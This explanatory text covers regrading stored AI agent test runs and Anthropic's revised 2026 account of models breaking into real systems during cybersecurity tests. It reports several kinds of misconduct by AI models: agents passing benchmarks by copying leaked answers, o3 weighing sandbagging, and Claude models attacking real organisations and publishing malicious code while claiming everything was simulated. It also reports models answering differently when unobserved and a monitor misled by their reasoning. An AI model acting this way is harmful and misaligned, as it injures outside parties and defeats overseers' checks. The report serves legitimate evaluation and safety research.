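Wrong grades on agent tests often come from ordinary mistakes rather than from a judge that objects to how its labels will be used. For example, an answer key may contradict the agent's instructions, or a grader may reject a correct number. Kirgis and colleagues collect examples that evaluators at several organisations found by reviewing their logs. How much an evaluator can correct without running the agent again depends on where the mistake is.

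### Half of an airline test set aside

The largest correction concerns τ-Bench Airline, the customer-service test from the first section. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy while it looks up and changes bookings. The score is *pass^5*, the probability that an agent gets a task right five times out of five, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts task *i* *n_i* times and succeeds *c_i* times, the estimate over *T* tasks is

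pass^5 = (1/T) × Σ_i C(c_i, 5) / C(n_i, 5)

where C(a, 5) is the number of ways to pick five runs out of *a*. This score is very sensitive to bad grading. If a grader wrongly failed one correct run in ten, a perfect agent would score 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

Kirgis and colleagues searched full logs of runs by 13 agents for tasks that agents passed less than 5 per cent of the time and tasks on which the more capable agents did worst. They gave two AI judges the transcripts, the policy and the answer key, then checked each task by hand. Besides the nine tasks whose answer key conflicted with the policy, they found eight with ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer and eight with database or grading errors.

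Kirgis and colleagues say that the original average of 20.8 per cent understated the agents' performance by nearly 50 per cent. That figure is relative to the agents' average without the 25 faulty tasks, which was 40.0 per cent. The difference is 19.2 percentage points, or 48 per cent of 40.0.

The average score rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent because 25 tasks, half the test by weight, were excluded rather than regraded. The agents must have averaged about 1.6 per cent on those tasks (twice 20.8, minus 40.0), and removing half a test with scores that low nearly doubles any average. Nobody knows how the agents would have done on repaired versions, so their score on a fully repaired test could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent.

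Some of the excluded runs could have been regraded. In two tasks the agents took the correct actions, but the grader marked them wrong because of a data-type error, and the stored actions are enough to correct the grades. In another task, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price. An agent's later steps responded to that broken tool, so an evaluator would have to fix the tool and run the agent again.

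The list of faulty tasks depends on judgment. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, 12 of which Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, nine of which they did. Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing that a team at Amazon had already reviewed the same test by hand. The two human reviews agree on 41 of the 50 tasks, whereas random lists of the same length would agree on about 25. Most of the faults are therefore probably real, although a different list would change the figure of 40.0 per cent somewhat.

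Without any new runs, Kirgis and colleagues also used the transcripts to check how often agents gave in when a customer pushed them to break the policy, which pass^5 does not measure. The simulated customer does this in 13 of the remaining tasks, and a judge identified the runs in which it worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, a difference that would matter to a shop choosing between them.

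### Graders that rejected good work

In two other cases, the grader was too harsh. HCAST is a set of tasks used by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST led to a 16 per cent underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Its grader accepted numerical answers only within intervals that were too narrow, which led to a 17 per cent underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

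Kirgis and colleagues do not give the scores before and after either correction, or say whether the percentages are relative or in percentage points. If the corrected score were 40 per cent, the original would be 33.2 per cent if the underestimate was a relative 17 per cent, but 23 per cent if it was 17 points. Kirgis and colleagues also name only one model for each bug. A reader who corrected only that model's score would repeat the mistake from the toxicity comparisons, which set new scores for some methods against old scores for others.

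To regrade CORE-Bench, an evaluator needs the submitted numbers and wider intervals. Many coding tests instead run checks on the files the agent leaves behind. A transcript may not contain those files in full, so an archive of such a test should include the final files as well as the conversation.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) made broader repairs, removing 15 tasks and updating 53, mostly because a description was confusing, an agent could easily cheat, or the scoring function had errors. For 13 of the updated tasks, METR changed only its estimate of how long the task takes a person. That estimate isn't used to run or grade the agent, so old runs of those tasks remain usable.

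### Passes by shortcut

Grading errors can also inflate an agent's score. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles, agents found write-ups online that contained the exact answers. Web-browsing agents went to the public dataset their questions came from, noted that they had found a benchmark, and copied the answers. On SWE-Bench, where agents fix bugs in real code, some read the project's version history and found a later state of the code. The final output was correct in each case, and the shortcut was visible only in the logged commands and page visits.

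Kirgis and colleagues give no corrected scores for these cases, and the right correction is not obvious. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs, 12 of them by a shortcut. Counting those 12 as failures gives 48 per cent. Leaving them out gives 48 of 88, or about 55 per cent. Neither figure shows what the agent would have scored without the shortcut, because it might still have passed some of the 12. Finding out would require blocking the shortcut and running those tasks again.

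Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark should predict what an agent will do elsewhere, where nobody has published the answer, so they disagree with people who would count every success and leave the score at 60 per cent. Their argument seems right in most cases, but a real attacker would also search for published write-ups, so someone estimating the risk of cyberattacks might want to count the passes that relied on them. An archive that keeps the transcript and labels the shortcut separately lets readers calculate the score either way.

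Graders need to count attempts to cheat separately from cheating that raised a score. OpenAI's o3 once looked for a solution that had leaked into a task's metadata and failed to find it. The attempt did not inflate its score, so lowering the score would be wrong, but a safety evaluator would still want to know about it.

### A correction that touched no transcript

A mistake can also enter after the grading. METR summarises a model's results as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In simplified form, the calculation fits a curve to the grades:

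P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half.

According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fitting procedure contained a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Fixing it cut recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on earlier models.

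A small change in the curve can change a model's time horizon by about a fifth. In an invented example, a model that succeeds on 80 per cent of four-hour tasks has a time horizon of 16 hours if *β* is 1 and 12.7 hours if *β* is 1.2. Recent models pass most of the tasks in the suite, so the point where they would fail half the time depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR says its results have become more sensitive to such choices as models saturate the suite.

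The table shows what each kind of mistake requires.

| Where the mistake lies | Example | What must survive | What must be done again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment | Upgrade tool changed only the price | Transcripts, to find the fault | The runs |
| Answer key or grader | Intervals too narrow for correct numbers | Submissions and final files | The grading |
| Statistical analysis | Faulty regularisation | The grade of every run | The calculation |

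### How Inspect stores scores

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for testing AI models, writes a log file for each task it evaluates. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log contains the input, output, target answer and scores for each *sample*, or attempt at a test item. UK AISI's field-by-field reference, *inspect_ai.log*, also lists the messages and events of the run, the versions of the software packages, and the scorers with their settings. Other fields record which version of the code produced the run and whether that code had changes not saved to version control.

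The raw record and the judgments therefore sit in separate fields of one file. An evaluator can run a test without scoring it and add scores later, or apply a new scorer to an old log. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* gives two separate choices for rescoring:

- **The scores.** By default, Inspect appends new scores beside the old ones. In overwrite mode it replaces them.
- **The file.** By default, Inspect writes a new file with "-scored" added to its name. The evaluator can choose to overwrite the original instead.

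The old scores are lost only if the evaluator overrides both defaults. If she overwrites the scores but saves the result to a new file, the original file still has them.

Appending a new score doesn't settle which score people should use. Inspect uses the first metric of the first score in the log as the headline figure, unless the test's designer has named one. After a correction, readers need to check which scorer produced that figure.

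Inspect handles manual corrections more carefully. When a reviewer edits a score through its editing function, the log keeps the original value and every later one, with an author, a time and an optional reason. Inspect also adds an entry to the sample's list of events and recalculates the averages. A reviewer can mark a sample as invalid in a similar way without deleting it.

These safeguards protect against accidents much better than against dishonesty. The "author" is whatever name the editor supplies, and the software lets anyone with write access change any other part of the log and save it. In a passage about running code from strangers' logs, UK AISI warns that "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". The fields for logs and samples include unique identifiers but no hash of the transcript.

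A log can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. UK AISI's *Changelog* shows that a release of Inspect on 25 October 2026 fixed a bug in which the logged inputs and outputs of a model call could change if the agent later edited a message. A release three days later stopped agents' commands from bypassing transcript recording. A hash taken at the end of an affected run would still match the log, so it would not reveal the error. Each log includes the version of Inspect that made it, so evaluators can at least identify the runs that need checking.

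Tools that import these logs can also keep the layers separate. Docent, the Transluce transcript-analysis tool that Kirgis and colleagues used, converts Inspect scores to a common format but keeps the original scores in a separate field, so a bad conversion does not destroy them.

### Transect's separate judging settings

Inspect was built mainly to record tests. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a package from the same institute for analysing the transcripts afterwards, which separates observation from interpretation further. The evaluator supplies the source transcripts and a reusable file, called a *Spec*, that defines the categories judges apply. She chooses the judge models and the number of repeated readings in separate settings. Transect then saves the results in a separate store, with links back to the transcript.

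The paper applies this to one long run in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to produce a machine-learning paper. The lead agent generated 580 outputs and delegated much of the work to 79 sub-agents. Opus 4.7 was also the judge and labelled each output five times by type of research activity. All five labels agreed for 474 outputs (81.7 per cent). Pilditch and colleagues stress that such agreement shows consistency, not correctness, and here the judge could also share the agent's blind spots.

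Only two of the 580 outputs received the label "Hypothesising". The agent may have come up with few ideas, or the judge may have missed ideas that appeared in passing, since each output could have only one main label. Because Transect stores the category definitions along with the prompts, inputs and individual responses, another evaluator could allow several labels per output and see whether "Hypothesising" is still rare.

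Transect's built-in classifiers also record how each label came about. The tables mark any parts of a run that no judge read directly and that inherited their label from a neighbouring part. If a second model reviews a label and changes it, Transect keeps the original label, the proposed one and the reviewer's stated confidence. The second model sees the first answer, so the review is not blind.

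An evaluator can reload a stored analysis without calling the judges again. This reproduces the old labels exactly, so it does not test whether a judge would give them again. Rerunning the analysis may not test this either, because Transect can reuse cached responses from earlier calls. An evaluator who did not know this could mistake reused responses for evidence of a perfectly consistent judge. Pilditch and colleagues advise starting each repeat with an empty cache.

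### A record design, field by field

These tools suggest a design with four kinds of entry. Saved entries are never edited, and each change is recorded as a new entry.

| Entry | Field | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Identifier | A unique name that other entries can cite |
| | Events | Inputs, outputs, tool calls and results, in order, with times |
| | Versions | The model, its instructions, its tools and the logging software |
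| | Final state | Files or database changes that the agent left behind |
| | Known gaps | Anything missing, such as hidden reasoning or shortened tool output |
| | Hash | A digest of the fields above, with a copy held elsewhere |
| Judgment | Transcript | The identifier and hash of what the judge read |
| | Judge | The classifier or model version and its settings |
| | Prompt | The full text the judge received, or enough to rebuild it |
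| | Response | The judge's output before any program turned it into a label |
| | Score, threshold and label | Three separate values |
| | Status | Judged, declined, failed, cut off or inherited |
| | Time | When the judge ran |
| Conclusion | Statement | What the analyst claims |
| | Grounds | The judgments and transcript lines it rests on |
| | Author and time | Who wrote it and when |
| Correction | Target | The entry it replaces or withdraws |
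| | Replacement | The new entry, if there is one |
| | Reason, author and time | Why someone made the change, who and when |

The hash should cover only what existed when the run ended, written out in a fixed order and format. In Inspect, adding a score or converting the log to another format changes the file, and editing a score also adds an event to the sample, so a hash of the whole file would soon stop matching.

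The judge may also receive much less than the full transcript. By default, one of Transect's built-in classifiers gives its judge excerpts of at most 300 characters from each message. If the judge misses something outside those excerpts, it has not made a mistake, but an auditor can tell this only if the judgment includes the text supplied or the rule for cutting it.

Storing the threshold apart from the scores lets people change the threshold without recomputing the scores. If a shop lowers its threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, it can apply the new value to its stored scores in seconds. If it had stored only the labels, it would have to run the classifier again.

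### The kettle refund under a new classifier

Suppose the online shop adopted this design before its agent refunded the leaking kettle. When the engineer discovers the faulty classifier prompt in August, the shop can now replace the classifier and rescore its stored transcripts, including those that the old one never flagged. The entries for the kettle now look like this:

```
T1  transcript   12 April, hash 7c1e..., known gaps: none
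J1  judgment     of T1, guard_v3, prompt 7
                 score 0.91, threshold 0.80, "violation", 12 April
C1  conclusion   "deliberately ignored the refund policy"
                 grounds: J1, analyst, 15 April
J2  judgment     of T1, guard_v4, prompt 8
                 score 0.76, threshold 0.70, "violation", 20 August
X1  correction   J2 replaces J1
                 reason: prompt 7 omitted the faulty-goods exception
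C2  conclusion   "refunded $64 without the required photograph;
                 motive not established"
                 grounds: J2, T1 lines 1, 6 and 7, reviewer, 21 August
X2  correction   C2 replaces C1
                 reason: neither J1 nor T1 is evidence of intent
```

The first score, 0.91, and the second, 0.76, come from different classifiers with different thresholds, so the drop does not mean that the violation became less likely. Both labels are "violation", and the second is better founded because the new prompt includes the exception.

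When the engineer replaces J1, a search for conclusions that cite it returns C1. The system should send C1 to a reviewer to decide whether it stands, since a conclusion can still hold after losing one of its grounds. The reviewer reads the transcript before looking at either score. She finds nothing in it that establishes intent, so she withdraws "deliberately ignored" and cites the lines she relied on.

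The shop could have prevented C1 by having its software reject any conclusion about intent that cites no transcript lines. An analyst could still cite irrelevant lines, but a reviewer would quickly notice.

If the board asks why the spring report counted 5,850 violations, the shop can reproduce that figure from the old entries by ignoring every entry made after the report. It can then publish the new classifier's count beside the old one. If the shop had overwritten J1, the spring figure would look like an arithmetic mistake or a made-up number.

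### What stored runs leave out

Regrading can only use what the log contains. In the research run they studied, Pilditch and colleagues found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written, but they could not classify the purpose of 558. Logging the file versions and the contents each agent read would have helped. Missing instructions cause a similar problem, because reading a project's version history is cheating only if the test was meant to exclude it.

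People also remove runs before analysis. Dubois and colleagues filtered out empty and incomplete runs when preparing their transcripts, which is reasonable for studying how often agents refuse tasks. The same filter would be harmful if some runs were incomplete because the agent had broken its own environment. A list of the excluded runs, with reasons, takes little space and lets others check the exclusions.

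Hidden reasoning is harder to replace. Kirgis and colleagues describe a run in which o3 considered doing badly on purpose but then answered honestly, so its final answer was the same as that of a model that had never considered it. Some developers return only a summary of the reasoning, or none, and a later judge learns little from finding no sign of deception in such a log. The transcript therefore needs a field for known gaps. Without one, "no deceptive reasoning found" and "no reasoning available" could end up as the same entry.

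Transcripts of long agent runs can be stored compactly. An agent's software typically resends the whole conversation with every call, so saving each call in full would store about 168,000 copies of messages for a 580-step conversation. Inspect now stores repeated messages once, and UK AISI reports that this and better compression make typical agent logs about ten times smaller. By default, though, Inspect saves the exact request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any errors. An evaluator who suspects that the software altered a message on its way to the model would need to have saved every exact request and response.

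Regrading every transcript can be expensive when runs are long. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading 100,000 shop conversations of 3,000 tokens each would cost $300. Reading 1,000 research runs of 13 million tokens each would cost $13,000, and reading them five times would cost $65,000. An evaluator could regrade a random sample first, then regrade the rest only if enough labels change to matter.

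### Choosing what to regrade after seeing the scores

The most serious risk is that evaluators look for mistakes only where they dislike the result. Suppose a grader passes 300 of 1,000 runs, 30 of them wrongly, and fails the other 700, 35 of them wrongly. The true pass rate is 30.5 per cent, so the original 30 per cent was nearly right. Rechecking only the failures would raise the score to 33.5 per cent, and rechecking only the passes would lower it to 27 per cent. Both scores are further from the true rate than the original, even though every correction is accurate.

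The τ-Bench review could find failed runs that deserved to pass, but not passed runs that deserved to fail, because its rubric told the judges to stop if a run had passed. The researchers also looked for tasks on which stronger agents did worse. This is a sensible way to find broken tasks, but it assumes that stronger agents should do better, and a test cleaned this way will tend to confirm that assumption. The faults they found were probably real, since they were checked by hand against the written policy, but those checks do not show how many undeserved passes remain in the other 25 tasks.

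Software defaults can have a similar effect. If an evaluator gives Transect several attempts at a task without saying which to analyse, Transect picks the earliest successful one. That attempt is useful for seeing how an agent solved a problem, but misleading as a description of how it usually behaves. Pilditch and colleagues say that evaluators who need all the attempts should select them explicitly.

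Evaluators can limit these problems by settling on a regrading rule before they calculate its effect on the scores. They should apply it to passes and failures alike, for every model in the comparison. Dubois and colleagues suggest finding suspicious passes by reading successful runs that took very few steps. If evaluators refine the rule on some transcripts, they can test the final version on others. Publishing the old and new scores together, with the runs whose grades changed, would let readers see how much of the improvement came from the agents and how much from the choice of what to recheck.

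## Anthropic's revised account of what its models believed

Rereading stored transcripts can change how researchers explain a model's behaviour, as well as how they grade it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published two accounts of the same test runs, six weeks apart. In the first, Anthropic said its models had attacked real computer systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In the second, it withdrew that explanation, although the transcripts had not changed.

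The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, cybersecurity tests in which a model tries to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did, because test environments from an outside company, Irregular, were misconfigured. In six runs, models got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these runs when it searched its records in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems.

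### One transcript under two explanations

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation", and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) In its second account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, Anthropic said it regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

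Anthropic came to worry most about a run by Claude Mythos 5. The model published malicious code in a public software library, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real company's database. In its chain of thought, it repeatedly called the internet a simulation. The table shows the evidence Anthropic had each time.

| Layer | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | The transcript, in which the model mostly calls the internet simulated and occasionally says it looks real | The same transcript, plus the model's outputs in new experiments |
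| Judgment | An automated search's selection of runs, and staff readings of key passages | AI graders' labels for the model's statements, answers and actions |
| Conclusion | The model believed it was in a simulation, "arguably reasonably" | The model showed biased reasoning and recklessness |

Anthropic uses *biased reasoning* to mean interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. It uses *recklessness* to mean a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still blamed the misconfiguration for letting the models out, and thought none of this would have happened in a properly isolated environment. But it had changed its mind about whether the models had then made an understandable mistake.

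The July report already contained evidence against its conclusion. Anthropic quoted Mythos 5's remark that publishing the code on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", and described the reasoning by which the model then dismissed this concern. It also wrote that a human participant would probably have realised, from the lengths the model went to, that this was no longer an exercise. A careful reader could have doubted the word "believed" on the day it appeared, because Anthropic had published some of the raw record alongside it.

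Anthropic revised its account in stages. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August 2026, it wrote of "motivated reasoning" but said only that the models *may* have read the evidence in a way that let them keep their belief. It listed questions it had not yet answered, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real.

### Evidence shown one piece at a time

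Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet by showing each tool output from the run, on its own, to a separate instance of the same model. These instances labelled 79 per cent of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, which Anthropic gives as 1 per cent of all actions. The reasoning described the output as part of the simulation in 72 per cent of cases and did not address whether it was real in the other 27 per cent.

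The 1 per cent can't be a share of the whole run, because three of its 1,881 actions would be 0.16 per cent. Anthropic's chart gives a more exact 1.1 per cent, which implies a set of about 270 actions.

The comparison also sets answers to a direct question against remarks the model happened to make while working, but that difference explains little of the gap. Excluding the cases where the model made no such remark, its reasoning favoured "real" in 1.1 out of every 73.1 cases, or 1.5 per cent.

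A better defence of the model is that its prompt ruled out internet access, information the separate instances did not have. Suppose the prompt made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each output was twice as likely from a real system as from a simulated one. If the outputs were independent, each would double the odds that the system was real. After seven outputs the odds would be 128 to 99, and after a hundred a sound reasoner would be almost certain it was real.

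But the outputs were not independent. A designer who makes one fake website convincing will probably do the same with the next, and Anthropic had pointed out in July that such tests often include realistic details on purpose. In the extreme case, a hundred convincing websites provide no more evidence than one. The 79 per cent figure therefore shows that the model could recognise the signs, but it doesn't prove that a fair reasoner in its position would have changed its mind.

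Some of the model's other behaviour is harder to excuse. When it found many real websites, it concluded that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment", treating evidence that the internet was real as evidence that it was simulated. Anthropic also found that the model never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation or on the real internet.

An internal research model, which attacked a different organisation, did run such tests. It used roughly 50,000 tokens on the question and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. During this stretch, it counted 31 per cent of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate instance counted 66 per cent. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5, because this model was trying to answer the question.

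### Questions in the middle of a run

Anthropic next cut the transcripts off at many points, inserted a question from a human, and recorded the model's answer. The question was usually whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might do so. By action 250 the share had fallen to about 15 per cent, and it was close to zero when the model published the code, around action 1,400.

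After the model's second *compaction*, the share jumped back to about 40 per cent. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can handle, the software compacts it by replacing the earlier part with a summary. Anthropic notes the jump without explaining it. One possibility is that a summary passes on some of the model's earlier interpretations and drops others, along with the evidence for them. Checking this would require the text from before each compaction as well as the summary.

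The answers also depended on who was supposed to read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13 per cent of the time under ordinary conditions and 27 per cent when the question came as a private note that its operators would not see. When the model conceded a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it took the concession back in 56 per cent of cases, saying that the environment was certainly simulated, and stopped or reduced what it was doing in 7 per cent. In one exchange the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. Asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent.

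These contradictions mean that at least some of the answers cannot be honest reports of a stable belief, but they don't show which ones. Anthropic found that small changes in wording altered the answers. For example, "What's going on?" often produced a different reply from a pointed question about the internet.

Claude Opus 4.7's account of its authorisation changed when Anthropic asked a more pointed question. The model had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that it did not. The second question may have made the model think properly for the first time, or the model may have just gone along with what the question implied. Either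 way, the answer is new text that the model wrote weeks after the event. An archive should store it with the exact question as the output of an experiment, not with the original run as the model's account of its motives.

### Editing the transcript and running it again

The most direct tests of the July explanation changed the evidence the model saw. If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, making them look more real should have made it attack less often. Anthropic went back to the point just before the model committed to its plan, added signs that the internet was real, and let the model continue from there many times.

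The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside its test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. In one continuation it wrote that it was looking at the real thing "or a very complete simulation" and was "proceeding regardless". So what the model said about its situation had little influence on what it did, at least at that point.

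When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the connection led to a live machine on the public internet, the model never went through with the original plan, and in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model had known the systems were real and didn't care. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between.

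Opus 4.7 responded to different clues. From early in the attack, its reasoning included acknowledgements that the company was real. Adding a record that showed an established business barely changed how often it acted against the company's systems (69 per cent before, 67 after). A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23 per cent, nearly all of it read-only, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Assuming that the model thought it had permission predicts this behaviour much better than assuming that it thought it was in a simulation.

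Rerunning transcripts also undermined a reassuring remark Anthropic had made in July. The newest of the three models, the internal research model, had stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. Anthropic said this fitted a pattern of more advanced models behaving better, though it warned that three incidents could not establish such a pattern. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the stop in the raw record was apparently lucky. If the model had the same chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within a hundred (1 − 0.945¹⁰). But Anthropic points out that the chances may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely.

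A weakness of all these experiments is that the model starts with a long history of its own harmful actions in its context, and may continue them simply because they are there. In the longer replays, another Claude model also made up the outside systems' responses, which may not have been realistic.

Anthropic therefore also ran new tests from the beginning, in simulated environments. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated something about the situation as fake. The models were right, because the environments were simulated, so these tests can't show whether a model was making excuses or had correctly worked out where it was.

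### What the activations add

Anthropic also used two tools on the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of description. The other, the T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word.

In 234 actions, the reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. In 44 of these (19 per cent), the autoencoder's description contained a signal that the environment was real. The T-lens found traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in comparable text. Anthropic treats both results as inconclusive by themselves, because the autoencoder's descriptions can contain fabrications and the T-lens produces only scores for single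 words.

The 19 per cent would be more informative alongside a figure for a run that really was simulated. One description mentions a "real" payment page, for instance, which might only mean that the page had loaded properly. The tool also described the model's answers as rationalisations in 103 of 2,430 cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the model was writing out an argument for carrying on, so the tool may just have described the text. The tool's descriptions are judgments about activations, though they may look like a direct view of the model's thoughts.

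Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Yet these are the two methods that depend on the model reporting honestly, and relying on the chain of thought led to the July mistake. The replays seem to be better evidence, but they require a working copy of the model. An organisation that had retired the model could only have reread its transcripts.

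### AI graders and a monitor that the reasoning persuaded

Most of the percentages above come from AI graders. Anthropic designed the graders and read outputs they flagged, but there were too many labels to check them all by hand. It says some graders may be badly designed or miscalibrated, and it has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

The formula for flag rates shows why. If a grader has the same sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp* in two conditions, with true rates p₁ and p₂, the false-alarm term cancels when one measured rate is subtracted from the other:

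q₁ − q₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(Se + Sp − 1)

A mediocre grader therefore makes a difference look smaller without reversing it. With *Se* and *Sp* both at 0.8, a true gap of 50 percentage points would come out as 30. This is guaranteed only if the grader's error rates are the same across conditions. They could differ here if the grader reads the inserted evidence along with the model's response, since Lynch and colleagues had already found that one sentence in a prompt could change the labels Claude judges gave. Checking a few hundred labels by hand in each condition would show whether the error rates differed.

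Anthropic ran its ordinary after-the-fact monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of actions, because Mythos 5's statements that everything was simulated led it to conclude that no real harm was taking place. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the inputs, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

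Removing the reasoning does not work in every case. With the internal research model, the monitor caught the run only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. An evaluator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and store the two labels separately. Transcripts whose two labels differ greatly would be good ones for a person to read.

### The runs that the first search missed

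In July, Anthropic described 141,006 runs as the runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In September, it called them the transcripts in which "we believed" Claude could have done so. The count depended on a judgment about which environments had a connection, and that judgment was wrong. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic had found another set with internet access, which included a fourth incident. In that incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's systems.

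The model had tried to give up after accidentally making its target unreachable, but a fault in the harness stopped it from ending the task. In its reasoning, it never called the environment simulated and treated the systems as part of the exercise. The July explanation would therefore not have fitted this run, even if the model's reasoning were taken at face value.

Nobody noticed the incident for seven months. Anthropic admitted in August that after most evaluations it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts. It had kept the rest, so it could still find the run, but keeping them did not ensure that anyone would review them.

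Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still catch four out of four about 6 per cent of the time. If the reviewing model read the chain of thought, a persuasive claim that everything was simulated could also have misled it, as it misled the monitor.

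The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* wrongly says that the largest scan was needed to find the incidents. Three came from the first search and one from the set that search had missed. The largest and presumably most expensive scan came later and added confidence but no new incidents, which matters to anyone deciding how much to search.

Anthropic did find less serious cases in its records. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts them into four categories. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude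 workarounds* that the form was an invented police tip. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than in the earlier incidents. It withheld the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't check its judgment of severity against most of the record.

The October categories mostly name actions, which a reader with the logs could confirm without deciding what Claude believed.

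### Words such as "believed"

Researchers studying animals have faced the same problem. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues taught a chimpanzee called Nim signs from American Sign Language. They collected more than 19,000 of Nim's sign combinations and found regularities that looked like the beginnings of grammar. For example, the sign for "more" tended to come first.

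Terrace, Petitto and colleagues then studied videotapes of the lessons. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), they reported that most of Nim's signs were prompted by what his teacher had just signed, and that he interrupted far more than a child does. A list of Nim's signs could not have revealed this because it would have left out the teachers' signs, which the tapes recorded.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this episode with research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. They argue that both fields have relied too much on anecdotes, lacked a clear theory, and attributed human traits too readily. They want researchers to state hypotheses and include control conditions.

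They usually criticise claims that make models look sinister. In July 2026, the word "believed" made a model look more innocent than it may have been. The analyst had gone beyond the transcript, as had the analyst in the kettle refund case, where the phrase "deliberately ignored" amounted to an accusation.

The September experiments include many of the controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, but the new conclusion also uses mental language, such as "recklessness". In American criminal law, a reckless person *consciously* disregards a serious risk, whereas Anthropic's definition requires only that the model keeps going when harm is possible. A lawyer who found the word in an incident record could easily read more into it than Anthropic meant. Anthropic's researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

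Banning words about belief from records would lose something useful, because different beliefs call for different fixes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people may treat a system as having beliefs when doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. By that standard, it is reasonable to say that Opus 4.7 believed it had permission, which suggests stating the permitted targets as a fix. Anthropic now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the evaluator is wrong about the network.

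The standard gives no such tidy answer for Mythos 5. "It believed the internet was simulated" wrongly predicts that signs of reality would deter it, and "it knew the internet was real" wrongly predicts that being told so would make no difference. A record can avoid forcing a choice by keeping three separate entries:

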